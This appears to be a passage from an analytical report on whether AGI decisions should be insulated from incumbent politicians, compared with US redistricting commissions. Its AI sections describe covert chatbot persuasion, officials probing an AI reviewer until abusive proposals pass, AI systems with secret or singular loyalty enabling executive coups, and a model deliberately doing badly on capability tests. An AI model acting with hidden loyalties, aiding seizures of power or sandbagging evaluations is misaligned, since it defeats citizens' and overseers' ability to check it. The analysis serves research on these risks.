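Profits on the government's Intel stake go to the Treasury, so the president can claim credit for good management but doesn't gain personal wealth. Officials can remove a conflict of interest over their own shares by selling them, but this one lasts as long as the government keeps its stake.

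Campaigning on a good investment is not itself a problem, because the first premise does not cover votes won with a popular policy. It applies only where officials protect the investment by hiding a risk or bending a rule. The Intel deal shows that officials have an opportunity to do this, but not that anyone has done it. A minority stake in a chipmaker also gives much less influence over AI than a stake in a leading developer would.

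### Persuading voters

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. An incumbent who could influence the political arguments those chatbots produce, or who had a better chatbot than the opposition's, might win votes.

Current models are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

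The human persuaders tested against AI included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved it 5.9 points less than AI did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader.

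The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims participants heard had almost no relation to their sense that the other side had made things up, which would help an incumbent with a weak case.

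The fourth experiment tested behavior. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. But a campaign needs persuasion to last only until voting day, so the fading would matter less if it reached people in the final week.

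The larger difficulty is getting people to have a persuasive conversation at all. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot over eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

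The first of those figures is the better guide to what an incumbent could do in secret. The second applies only when voters sit through an argument, and as Velez and colleagues observe, a chatbot cannot make them do that. They conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to talk with a chatbot, probably overstate the danger to democracy.

A shift of 1 point is small, but it could decide a very close race. Suppose that half of all voters used a slanted chatbot, and that it moved their votes as much as it moved views on that economic policy. Half a percent of the electorate would switch sides, which would change the gap between two parties by one point. This estimate is generous, because people probably hold on to their choice of party more firmly than to their view of one economic policy.

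Evidence that AI persuades voters in real campaigns is weaker than laboratory results would suggest. Chen, Kalla and Le (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Yet Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use it. Simon (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026) likewise expects that turning the ability into real influence may be harder than demonstrating it. The lack of evidence counts against the idea that persuasive AI has already changed elections, but it is not conclusive, because covert persuasion would be difficult to detect.

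Persuasive AI, too, gives incumbents an advantage only if they control who gets the best models or which positions the models will argue for. Otherwise, a challenger can rent the same models, and cheap persuasion might help a poorly funded campaign most. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI suppliers could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will defend, even if both sides had equal access. An officeholder with power over the suppliers could do the same through them. Trump's 2025 order on "ideological neutrality" applies only to the models federal agencies use. An incumbent would gain much more from controlling a similar standard for the chatbots the public uses.

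### Learning what an AI reviewer will pass

Governments also want AI to help make administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a permit or open an investigation. Because language models make unpredictable mistakes, agencies check them with fixed criteria, requirements to give reasons, and logs that an auditor can read. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), Andrew Peterson's formal model from the previous section, explains how a later government could turn these checks to its own use.

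The model divides an executive's possible actions into clearly allowed, clearly forbidden, and contested. A review system must either pass or flag each proposed action, and its answers must be consistent to be defensible. But that consistency lets an insider learn exactly where the boundary between passed and flagged actions lies. Peterson calls this boundary the "alignment surface".

A president who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law ordinarily needs many officials to read the rules selectively and give matching justifications. Some will refuse, some will do it badly, and one may tell a journalist. If the agency runs on an AI review process, a few loyal officials can revise one case until it meets the AI's criteria, then use the same wording in thousands of others.

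As a hypothetical example, if the system wrongly passes one abusive proposal in twenty, an official who may submit only once has a 5 percent chance of success. An official who can try fifty versions has about a 92 percent chance that at least one will pass, provided the system's errors are independent. Limits on how often insiders may test the system therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

Peterson finds that better records and clearer standards reduce abuse at first, because they expose blatant violations. Once officials stop committing those, the remaining abuse is in contested areas, where more standardization mostly helps insiders learn what they can get away with. Peterson concludes that governments should judge a safeguard partly by what a hostile successor could learn from it, not that they should give up audits or standards.

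The model is theoretical and includes no case of a government that has done this. It starts from existing practice, since governments have already introduced impact assessments, public registers and logging rules for their AI systems. The model also complicates the first premise, because the politicians who set up an AI review system do not know who will inherit it. Those who expect to lose the next election have a stronger reason to make the system hard to abuse than those who expect to stay in office.

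### Replacing people who might refuse

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organization Forethought, examines how AI could free a leader from depending on soldiers and officials. The report counts "executive coups", in which a lawful head of state gradually escapes the limits on the office, as well as military takeovers. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and identifies three risk factors.

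Advanced AI could give officeholders three kinds of advantage. The first is AI that is loyal to a single leader. A leader has to earn the loyalty of soldiers and civil servants, who have consciences, friends and careers to protect, but could have AI systems trained to follow the leader's orders. The second is secret loyalty, in which an AI system passes its security tests but follows the orders of a person whose control is hidden. The third is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, propaganda or cyberattacks.

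These are not all equally relevant to elected incumbents. According to the report, the heads of AI projects are the most likely source of secret loyalties, because they control how the systems are built. Singular loyalty is more tempting for a head of state, who already has the authority to give orders and only needs to remove the people who might refuse them. Exclusive access could tempt either, and officials could demand it in the name of national security.

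Replacing staff with copies of one AI system could make a leader's illegal orders more likely to be carried out. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of twenty officials, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty comply is only about 12 percent. If twenty copies of an AI system with the same 10 percent chance of refusing did these jobs instead, they would probably all make the same choice because they are identical, and the chance that the order goes through would rise to about 90 percent.

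If the designers had instead trained the system to refuse illegal orders reliably, all twenty copies would refuse, and the leader would face a firmer check than human staff provide. Human officials also sometimes obstruct lawful orders from elected leaders. The effect of using AI therefore depends on who decides how the system responds to doubtful orders, and an incumbent has a strong interest in making that decision.

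*AI-enabled coups* describes how officeholders could use AI to gain power without openly breaking the law. A popular president announces that AI will be used throughout the executive branch, with priority for presidential directives and minimal legal checks. The press objects and some officials resign, but the president goes ahead, and the courts allow it under pressure. With fewer people in a position to refuse or leak, the government can then use AI for surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of political opponents. Strikes and civil disobedience become much less effective once AI can do the work of those who leave their posts. A leader with exclusive access to the best systems could also use them to find weak points in constitutional safeguards.

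Each step has an innocent justification, such as saving money or improving services, and the president may not intend a coup at first. This resembles the backsliding that Luo and Przeworski describe, but with AI, by the time voters or judges wanted to stop the process, the officials who might have carried out their decisions would be gone.

The evidence for this channel consists of scenarios. The report says that all three risk factors require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, but singular and secret loyalties become dangerous only when armies and agencies also hand important work to AI. The report predicts pressure to use systems that follow the law and established rules instead, especially in the military, where scrutiny is intense. It says this pressure probably won't always prevail against a determined head of state or the fear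 of falling behind a rival power.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises a small version of the same problem. The company had written its refusal to allow mass surveillance into a contract in advance, and "any lawful use" would have removed it. The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument that voters can remove a president but did not choose Amodei and cannot dismiss him. But a promise to use AI lawfully protects people only as far as the law does. Legislators wrote much of surveillance law when watching millions of people required thousands of willing staff, and they had little reason to forbid what no government could do. The officials who wanted the restriction lifted would also be among the first to interpret the remaining law.

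## The record of independent redistricting and electoral commissions

If the argument's fourth premise is right, commissions should draw maps that favor the governing party less than legislators' maps do. The American states are a good place to test this because they have tried many arrangements. After the 2020 census, commissions drew the first version of the map in 15 of the 44 states with more than one congressional district (McCartan, Kenny and colleagues, 2026, *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors*). Some of these commissions had final authority over the map, while others sent theirs to a legislature that could reject it and draw its own.

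### Choosing the members and adopting the map

California voters created their commission in 2008 and gave it the power to draw the congressional map in 2010. It has 14 members: five Democrats, five Republicans and four people from neither party. Voters can apply, but recent candidates, party employees, lobbyists and large donors cannot serve. Three state auditors narrow the applicants to 60 finalists. The legislature's four party leaders may strike up to 24 of the finalists but cannot add anyone. The state auditor then draws eight commissioners at random, and those eight choose the other six. A map needs nine votes, three from each group.

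Michigan relies even more on chance. Its commission, which voters approved in 2018, has four Democrats, four Republicans and five members from neither party. State officials draw 200 semifinalists by lot, weighting the draw so that they resemble the state's population. Legislative leaders may strike up to 20, and a second lottery fills the seats. A map needs a majority that includes at least two Democrats, two Republicans and two unaffiliated members. If no map gets that majority, the commissioners rank competing maps by points. A party's members therefore gain little by blocking a map, because the decision won't pass to a body that favors them more.

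Ohio and New York left politicians with much more control. Ohio's legislature draws first, but a map can last the whole decade only with substantial support from both parties. If the legislature fails to pass one, a commission of seven politicians takes over. If the commission also fails, the legislature can pass a map by simple majority, but that map lasts only four years. After the 2020 census, Ohio's Republicans adopted a map without Democratic votes, so the state constitution required a new one before the 2026 election (Cameron 2026, *Why Republican redistricting flopped*).

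In New York, legislative leaders appoint eight of the ten commissioners, and those eight choose the other two. The commission could not agree on a map after the 2020 census, so the task passed to the legislature. McCartan and colleagues write that the legislature adopted a map that Republicans and civil rights groups criticized as a Democratic gerrymander. The state's highest court struck it down in 2022 and had an outside expert draw another. Under these rules, the party controlling the legislature stood to gain if the commission failed, so its appointees had little reason to compromise.

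New York's legislature had a veto point, a stage at which a person or party can block a decision, but Michigan's has none.

Australia and Canada rely on officials and judges instead of party balance. In each Australian state, the national electoral commissioner, a senior electoral officer, the surveyor-general and the auditor-general draw the federal boundaries. A larger panel chaired by a judge hears objections, and since 1984 parliament has had no vote on the result. Canada sets up a three-member commission for each province after every ten-year census. The province's chief justice names a judge to lead it, and the Speaker of the House of Commons names the other two members. Members of parliament can object to a proposed map, but the commission decides. This model would be hard to copy in many US states because they elect their judges, in some cases on party tickets.

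### Reducing each state's rules to one number

McCartan and colleagues coded 14 features of each state's redistricting procedure, such as who draws first, who can veto a map and whether courts can review it. A simple comparison of states with and without commissions would have put Michigan and New York in the same group. The study covered 87 cases, 43 states after the 2010 census and 44 after 2020, with 58 different combinations of rules. These were far too many to compare one by one, so the researchers used game theory to give each procedure a single score.

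The researchers model redistricting as a game between the two parties. Whoever draws a map chooses its bias, from −4 (as Democratic as possible) to +4 (as Republican as possible). A map with bias x is worth x to the Republicans and −x to the Democrats, so one party's gain is the other's loss. Courts and nonpartisan commissions do not try to win, and the model assigns probabilities to what they do. The researchers solve the game backward from the last step, assuming each party foresees how the others will respond.

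Suppose a Republican legislature can pass either a map with a bias of 4, which a court would replace with a neutral map three times in four, or a map with a bias of 2, which the court would replace one time in four. After accounting for the court, the average bias would be 1 for the first map and 1.5 for the second. The legislature therefore picks the second map before any court has acted, and the procedure gets a score of 1.5.

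This score, which McCartan and colleagues call "leeway", measures how far political actors can tilt the final map. Realized leeway uses the parties that held each office. Maximum leeway assumes one party holds them all, so it measures the strength of the rules regardless of who won the last election. Michigan's maximum leeway fell from close to 4 after the 2010 census, when the legislature and governor controlled the map, to 0 after the 2020 census, when the commission did.

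The scores depend on 19 assumptions, such as how often courts intervene, but the states' ranking hardly changed when the researchers tried 200 different sets of values. The model was less good at predicting which institution would draw the final map. On average, it gave a probability of about 64 percent to the institution that did, and it overestimated how often courts would step in. The researchers think this error makes leeway look slightly too low in states where courts can review maps.

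### Separating manipulation from geography

A party can win extra seats without manipulating the map. Many Democrats live in cities, so even a neutral map may concentrate them in a few districts. McCartan and colleagues therefore had a computer draw many maps that followed each state's rules but ignored party. They defined "excess" seats as the difference between the seats Republicans could expect under the real map and the average under the simulated ones. After the 2020 census, the difference ranged from 1.78 extra Republican seats in Texas to 1.57 extra Democratic seats in Illinois.

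States that adopt commissions may also differ from other states in ways that would have changed their maps anyway. To allow for this, the study uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time:

effect of reform = change in reformed states − change in similar unreformed states.

If excess seats fell by 0.7 in a reformed state but rose by 0.1 in a similar state without reform, the estimated effect of reform would be a fall of 0.8. The study uses the same logic to test whether bigger cuts in leeway between the two redistricting cycles went with bigger improvements in the maps.

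The method assumes that the two groups of states would have followed the same trend without reform. The researchers could not check this against earlier decades because the local election results they needed are not public. But they ran the same analysis on presidential vote shares, which district lines should not affect, and found an effect close to zero. This makes a hidden difference between the groups less likely but does not rule it out.

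### What the reforms changed

McCartan and colleagues estimate that moving from a one-party legislature to an independent commission removes about 0.5 excess seats per state and raises the share of competitive seats from 25 to 38 percent. Their detailed figures for a four-point cut in maximum leeway, like Michigan's, are somewhat higher, with about 0.6 excess seats removed (95 percent interval 0.06 to 1.20) and the share of competitive seats rising from 25 to 43 percent. In these figures, an evenly split district counts as one competitive seat, and a district split 60 to 40 counts as 0.14 of one.

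Gerrymandering usually gains a party less than one or two seats per state, so half a seat is a large share of that gain. But the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

The study also projects what would happen if every state adopted the rules of one of three states. The researchers call these projections exploratory because they extend the results well beyond the states that have tried each reform.

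| Rules adopted nationwide | Who keeps control | Extra Democratic House seats | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's | Commission draws, and no party has a veto | 7.8 | 2.1 to 13.9 |
| Ohio's | Legislature draws, subject to supermajority rules and a bipartisan backup commission | 6.0 | 1.8 to 10.7 |
| New York's | Commission draws, but politicians can veto | 3.0 | −0.2 to 6.6 |

Democrats gain in all three cases because geography and existing gerrymanders together favored Republicans, not because commissions lean toward Democrats. Having a commission draw the first map achieves little if politicians can reject it. Ohio's rules have a larger estimated effect than New York's, even though Ohio's legislature draws its own map and a commission draws New York's first map.

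The study has other limits besides its small sample. Its model treats the parties as pure opponents, so it leaves out deals between them, such as the one that protected both parties' incumbents in California in 2001. A more flexible statistical model gave smaller effects in the same direction. Estimates for single states can also be very uncertain. The estimate for Michigan is 1.25 fewer Republican seats, with an interval that includes zero.

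Christopher Warshaw, Eric McGhee and Michal Migurski reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method in their 2022 study of the new maps, which they summarize in Good Authority. They used the "efficiency gap", which compares how many votes each party wastes on losing candidates or on winners who already had enough. In the earlier example of packing, the party that wins three of five districts with half of the 500 votes wastes 100 votes and its opponents waste 150, so the efficiency gap is 50 out of 500, or 10 percent.

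In the study, maps drawn by Democrats had an average gap of about 10 percent in favor of Democrats, and maps drawn by Republicans had a similar gap in favor of Republicans. The average for commissions was indistinguishable from zero. Commissions also drew competitive congressional districts about 10 percentage points more often than partisan legislatures did, although the difference was only 2.5 points for state legislative districts. But courts and divided governments drew maps as fair as the commissions' maps. Fairness therefore seems to depend on no single party controlling the map, and a commission is one of several ways to arrange that.

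Coriale, Kolliner and Kaplan (2025), in *Political Control Over Redistricting and the Partisan Balance in Congress*, found that when Republicans controlled redistricting, their share of House seats rose by 8.2 percentage points over the next three elections. Democrats gained significantly from controlling it only in large states.

Wang and Sippy, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, reviewed all fifty states from 2021 to 2024 and reached the same conclusion about veto points. Maps were less biased and more competitive where a commission had final authority over them, its membership was balanced and included nonpartisans, and courts could enforce the rules. Legislatures often undid the work of commissions that could only advise or that one party dominated.

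McCartan and colleagues list five earlier studies, published between 2012 and 2018, that found independent redistricting had little or no effect on outcomes such as competition and bias. In one, John Henderson, Brian Hamel and Aaron Goldzimer concluded that independent map-drawers protected incumbents about as much as legislatures did. In another, Thad Kousser, Justin Phillips and Boris Shor found that California's reforms had not brought legislators closer to the views of the average voter in their districts.

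These results conflict less than they seem to. Much of the older work grouped states by who drew the map, which put strong and weak commissions together. Some of it also measured outcomes that a fair map may not change. For example, a map that favors neither party can still have many safe districts, because many neighborhoods vote heavily for one side. The evidence for the fourth premise is therefore good on partisan bias, weaker on competition and poor on whether legislators represent their voters better.

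### The charge against California's first commission

In December 2011 the news organization ProPublica reported that Democrats had steered California's new commission. The commission had to keep "communities of interest" together, so it invited the public to describe them. According to ProPublica, Democratic members of Congress and their allies worked out which lines would suit them and organized local groups to ask for those lines without revealing the connection. The commissioners had decided not to look at party data, to avoid favoring anyone, and this made it harder for them to notice the Democrats' influence.

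Commissioners replied that they had heard from thousands of people and had weighed the testimony instead of simply accepting it. The next election also counts against the idea that incumbents had protected themselves. Seven of California's House members lost their seats in November 2012, whereas only one of the state's congressional seats had changed party in the previous decade.

This reply answers the charge of protecting incumbents better than the charge of helping the party. Four of the seven defeated incumbents were Democrats who lost to other Democrats, and the party gained four seats overall. Population changes and a growing Democratic vote could explain the gains, so the gains do not prove that the steering worked. But commission members with no stake in the outcome can still depend on information from people who have one.

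Unselfish commissioners can also make serious mistakes. In 2023, federal judges threw out 13 state legislative districts around Detroit because Michigan's redistricting commission had relied too heavily on race in drawing them. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the commissioners wanted to help a party or themselves.

### The redistricting contest of 2025 and 2026

Independent commissions draw maps for their own states, but the House of Representatives is a national body. This became a problem when Texas Republicans redrew their state's map in 2025 to gain five seats. A lower court found that the legislature had probably sorted voters by race, but the Supreme Court allowed the map in December, according to Michigan Public's *After Texas ruling, Trump and Republicans head to 2026* (2025).

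California's Democrats wanted to respond by redrawing five Republican seats, but the state constitution gave the commission control of the congressional map, so they had to ask the voters. In November 2025 about 64 percent voted for Proposition 50, which replaced the commission's map with one from the Democratic legislature through the 2030 elections. The commission kept its other duties and will draw the next congressional map after the 2030 census.

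More states followed. In April 2026, six months before the midterms, the Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais*, which encouraged further redraws in the South. By June, eight states had new maps that Republicans hoped would gain them up to 16 seats, while new maps in California and Utah could gain Democrats up to six, according to PBS's *Republicans won the redistricting battle*. About two in five Americans lived in a state with new districts. In Virginia, voters narrowly approved a plan that was expected to give Democrats three or four more seats, according to Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle?* A court then ruled that legislators had violated the state constitution when they put the plan on the ballot, as PBS's *A state-by-state guide to the redistricting fight* reports.

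Republicans also gave up on redrawing maps in six states, including Indiana, Kansas and Georgia. *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump’s Gerrymandering Scheme* (Bisognano, 2026) attributes this to public opposition, though Bisognano leads a Democratic group that campaigned against the maps.

The new maps made it harder for Democrats to win the House. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) calculated in June that Democrats needed to run 4.9 points ahead of Kamala Harris's 2024 margins to win a majority, up from 3.1 points under the old maps. Running four points ahead would have won them the House under the old maps but not under the new ones.

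Democrats did much better than that in November, winning at least 257 of the 435 seats. By November 5, they had won 11 of the 15 seats that Republicans had redrawn to flip, Republicans had won two, and two were undecided, according to ABC News' *Who won the redistricting war?* (2026). Democrats won all five of the redrawn seats in California. In Texas, Republicans flipped only one of their five targets and lost two seats they already held (Hammann and Birenbaum, *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation*, 2026).

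### Whether voters corrected the self-dealing

The redraws, which many people concluded had backfired, should be compared with what would have happened under the old maps in the same election. Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, made a rough estimate by applying each state's swing toward Democrats to its previous districts. In Texas, Republicans would probably have lost the same two seats. In North Carolina, where Democrats were leading in ten of the 14 districts, the old map would have produced the same result. Trende warns that these estimates are uncertain because incumbents might have faced different opponents or kept more loyal voters in their old districts.

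Rakich's *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (2026) found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. According to a *New York Times* analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), mid-decade redistricting backfired only in North Carolina, and barely. The analysis estimated that with party-blind maps everywhere, Democrats might have won close to two-thirds of the House, with almost 20 more seats in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone.

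Voters removed the House majority that the maps were meant to protect, but the advantage built into the maps remains. Voters also had many other reasons to oppose Republicans, so the result was not necessarily a punishment for gerrymandering. This is consistent with Aarslew's survey experiments, in which a party's supporters hardly changed their votes after it gerrymandered. In a closer year, the same maps could have decided who controlled the House, and most will still be in force in 2028 unless a state or court replaces them.

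The effect on competition is less clear. Kosuke Imai, one of McCartan's co-authors, told Cameron before the election that gerrymandering reduces competition even when the party responsible loses seats. Press analyses had found that the new maps cut the number of competitive seats from five to one in Florida and from two to none in Texas. Rodden, in *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?*, pointed out that Democratic strategists and bettors considered many of the supposedly safe seats competitive, and in Texas they were right, at least in a landslide.

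Missouri's voters acted more directly. In November they rejected the Republican map itself and limited the legislature's power to pass another, according to Wolf (2026), in *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*. Opponents had kept the map out of use for 2026, so it had not affected an election. A vote on a single map avoids the main weakness of an ordinary election, in which voters must weigh a gerrymander against everything else a party has done.

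Missouri's vote is encouraging for Kang's proposal that voters should have to approve every map, because a state that usually votes Republican rejected a Republican gerrymander. California's vote is much less encouraging, because most voters there knowingly approved a map that favored their own side. In November 2026, Maryland's voters also approved a measure that makes it legally easier for their Democratic legislature to redraw the state's map before 2028, according to ABC News' *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026). A statewide vote gives the minority party little protection when the majority sees the map as a way to help its own party nationally.

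### When insulation binds only one side

California's stronger rules required its Democratic legislature to get voters' approval before replacing the commission's map, while the Republican legislature in Texas could redraw its map without anyone else's approval.

A fairer map in one state can make the national result less fair. Suppose that one state's map gives Republicans three extra seats and another's gives Democrats three, so the two gerrymanders cancel out in Congress. If the Democratic state alone adopts an independent commission, Republicans gain a national advantage of three seats. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) found that gerrymandering was widespread after the 2020 census but mostly canceled out nationally, leaving Republicans with about two extra seats.

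Proposition 50 gave the map back to politicians with a stake in it, and Californians who had nothing to do with the Texas map lost the districts that the commission had drawn for them. Supporters could reasonably say that keeping the commission's map would have rewarded Texas. The proposition was also temporary, and the public voted on it. But its benefit to Democrats may have been small in 2026. Trende estimates that even under the commission's map, Republicans would have fallen from nine seats in California to four or five. The new districts would probably have mattered more in a closer election.

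Nobody could have known in 2025 how large the Democratic victory would be, so California's leaders had good reason to fear that they would lose the House if they didn't redraw their districts. A threat to retaliate might also deter the other party. The political scientist Costas Panagopoulos told Lee (2026), in *What Democrats’ Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle*, that Republicans may now be more reluctant to redraw. But California's threat did not stop Texas, and several other Republican states redrew their districts after California had carried it out.

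A national rule would remove the reason to retaliate. Hakeem Jeffries, who will be Speaker of the House in January, wants to ban partisan gerrymandering and mid-decade redraws within the new Congress's first year. He has also said that Democrats will not "unilaterally disarm" in the meantime. A ban would need the signature of President Trump, who started the redistricting contest, or enough votes to override his veto.

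### Why legislatures seldom create strong commissions

For a legislature to create an independent commission, politicians who control the district map would have to vote to give up their advantage. Warshaw, McGhee and Migurski consider this unlikely, and Wang and Sippy found that the successful commissions typically came from ballot initiatives, in which citizens propose a law or constitutional amendment and voters adopt it. Initiatives avoid the conflict of interest because they do not need the legislature's approval. Voters created the commissions in Arizona, California and Michigan this way. New York's commission came from the legislature, which may help explain why legislators kept the final say.

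In many states, including Texas, North Carolina and New York, citizens cannot put a constitutional amendment on the ballot by petition. Where they can, politicians may still influence the vote. In 2024, Ohio campaigners proposed that a citizens' commission draw the state's districts instead of politicians. A Republican-led board wrote in the official ballot description that the new commission would be required to gerrymander, and voters rejected the measure.

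Elected officials have also fought redistricting reforms after voters approved them. In 2011 Arizona's Republican governor and state senate removed the head of the state's commission, and the state supreme court reinstated her within weeks. The legislature then sued to recover its power over the congressional map and lost 5–4 at the US Supreme Court in 2015. Utah's voters approved a law against partisan maps in 2018, and the legislature repealed it two years later. The courts later revived the law, and a judge relied on it to impose the map that gave Democrats a seat in Salt Lake City in 2026.

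Incumbents sometimes agree to give up control of redistricting, most plausibly when they cannot tell who will control the next map. Canada's parliament created its boundary commissions in 1964, when the governing Liberals had no majority. In Virginia, both parties voted in 2019 for a commission made up half of legislators and half of citizens, when Republicans held a narrow majority that they might soon lose. The state constitution required a second vote after the next election, which Democrats won. Most Democrats in the lower house then voted against the commission, and it passed only because nine Democrats joined the Republicans in supporting it.

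Wisconsin Democrats face the same choice after winning full control of the state's government in the November 2026 midterms, under a congressional map that had long favored Republicans. They could use their majority to set up a commission, but their legislative leaders are seriously considering drawing a new map themselves, and the incoming governor told a local television station that he would sign it, ABC News reports.

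## How far AGI decisions resemble drawing electoral districts

Commissions with the final say over a map have reduced partisan bias, but this supports the argument about AGI only if AGI decisions share the features of redistricting that let commissions work. The conflict of interest also arises outside redistricting. In *Institutions Protecting Constitutional Democracy*, Tushnet (2020) examines the bodies that newer constitutions have set up alongside the legislature, executive and courts, such as those in a chapter of South Africa's constitution. He argues that a particular type of conflict of interest justifies creating them. Neither Tushnet nor Pettit applies the idea to AGI, so the comparison that follows and its conclusions are original analysis.

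### What makes a map suitable for a commission

A redistricting commission does one job, once a decade. Its main rules, such as equal population and connected territory, are simple enough for all parties to accept before anyone knows whom they will help. Pettit's examples of officials who should work at arm's length from politicians include auditors, statisticians and the census bureau, whose jobs are also well defined.

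An AGI board would have a much wider job than a commission that draws electoral districts. The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design would vote on each model before and after the first stage of training, before any internal use, and whenever the model was to get access to new systems, data or computing power. Each vote could raise new questions. The US government has not settled the rules for even much simpler decisions. In June 2026 Axios described federal AI policy as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A board that decided case by case without clear rules would be making policy, which is the job of elected politicians.

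Outsiders can also check a map for partisan bias. The census, the election results and the map itself are public, so researchers can compare the map with simulated ones drawn without regard to party, as McCartan and colleagues did.

Little of this is possible when the government reviews a new AI model. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Next Web reported in August that the thresholds were also classified, and that the White House was withholding the review framework even though it was not classified. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders did not know, among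 other things, which models it covered. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will not learn the criteria, the reasoning behind the results or who gets early access. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

Publishing everything would help, but less than it does with maps. Suppose that a company friendly to the government and a hostile one each submit ten models, and officials hold back one of the friendly company's and six of the hostile company's. If officials had picked the seven at random, at least six would come from the hostile company only about 3 percent of the time. But the hostile company's models might be more dangerous, and no computer can generate a thousand impartial decisions about the same models for comparison. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that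 a model may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, so safety tests may not settle the question either. AI also has no agreed standard like the one for US nuclear reactors, where regulators can ask whether a design keeps the expected frequency of a large core meltdown below one in 10,000 years.

Almost every line on a district map affects somebody's chance of winning a seat, so the conflict of interest covers nearly the whole decision. In a decision about releasing an AI model, the conflict usually covers only a small part. Whether the model would help criminals attack a hospital, for example, has nothing to do with who wins the next election. Giving the whole decision to an insulated body would remove the small electoral interest, but voters would also lose their say over the rest of the decision. The argument's fifth premise, that less bias is worth the loss of electoral control,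 is therefore harder to satisfy for AI models than for districts.

A redistricting commission also has little power once its map is final. It may have to defend the map in court or fix it, but politicians and companies don't need its approval for anything. An AGI board would keep its power as long as companies kept building models.

Redistricting commissions usually have months to publish drafts and hear objections, but some AI decisions would not allow that much time. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by July 8 the administration had reportedly cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Hastings-Woodhouse plans for much faster decisions, because experts disagree about how quickly a model could escape control.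 In her design, a junior engineer who suspected imminent danger could halt training at once. A written justification might follow within the hour, and the case could reach the board a few hours later. That leaves no time for a public hearing, though rules about AI in election campaigns could easily wait for one.

Finally, some AI decisions require secrecy, while drawing a district map requires hardly any. Publishing a test of hacking ability could give attackers useful information, or help a developer train a model to pass it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), backed by groups ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, accepts that the government may have to withhold parts of its framework, but still calls for it to disclose the standards, structure and operational details.

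Secrecy is a particular problem for a body insulated from voters, because public criticism is one of the few things that still restrain it. Pettit compares citizens to newspaper editors, who influence writers even when they change nothing, because writers expect them to read the copy. Citizens cannot influence a body in this way if they never see its decisions.

### Six decisions compared

AGI decisions differ greatly in how many of these features they have, and they also differ in how much they help incumbents. In the table, a gain "favors incumbents as such" if any party would get it from being in office, whatever its policies.

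| Decision | Who gains | Favors incumbents as such? | Makes them harder to remove? | Could outsiders detect abuse? | Resemblance to redistricting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using government AI in campaigns | The party in office | Yes | Yes, especially in close races | Partly, if agencies keep logs | Strong |
| Political neutrality standards for public AI services | Whoever defines neutrality | Yes, if the government does | Yes, if many voters use the services | Often, by testing the answers | Fairly strong |
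| Opposition and legislative access to government AI | The party that controls the executive | Yes | Yes, by weakening rivals and scrutiny | Yes, if the list of users is public | Strong |
| Release approval close to an election | Favored companies, sometimes the party in office | Partly | Occasionally | Rarely | Mixed |
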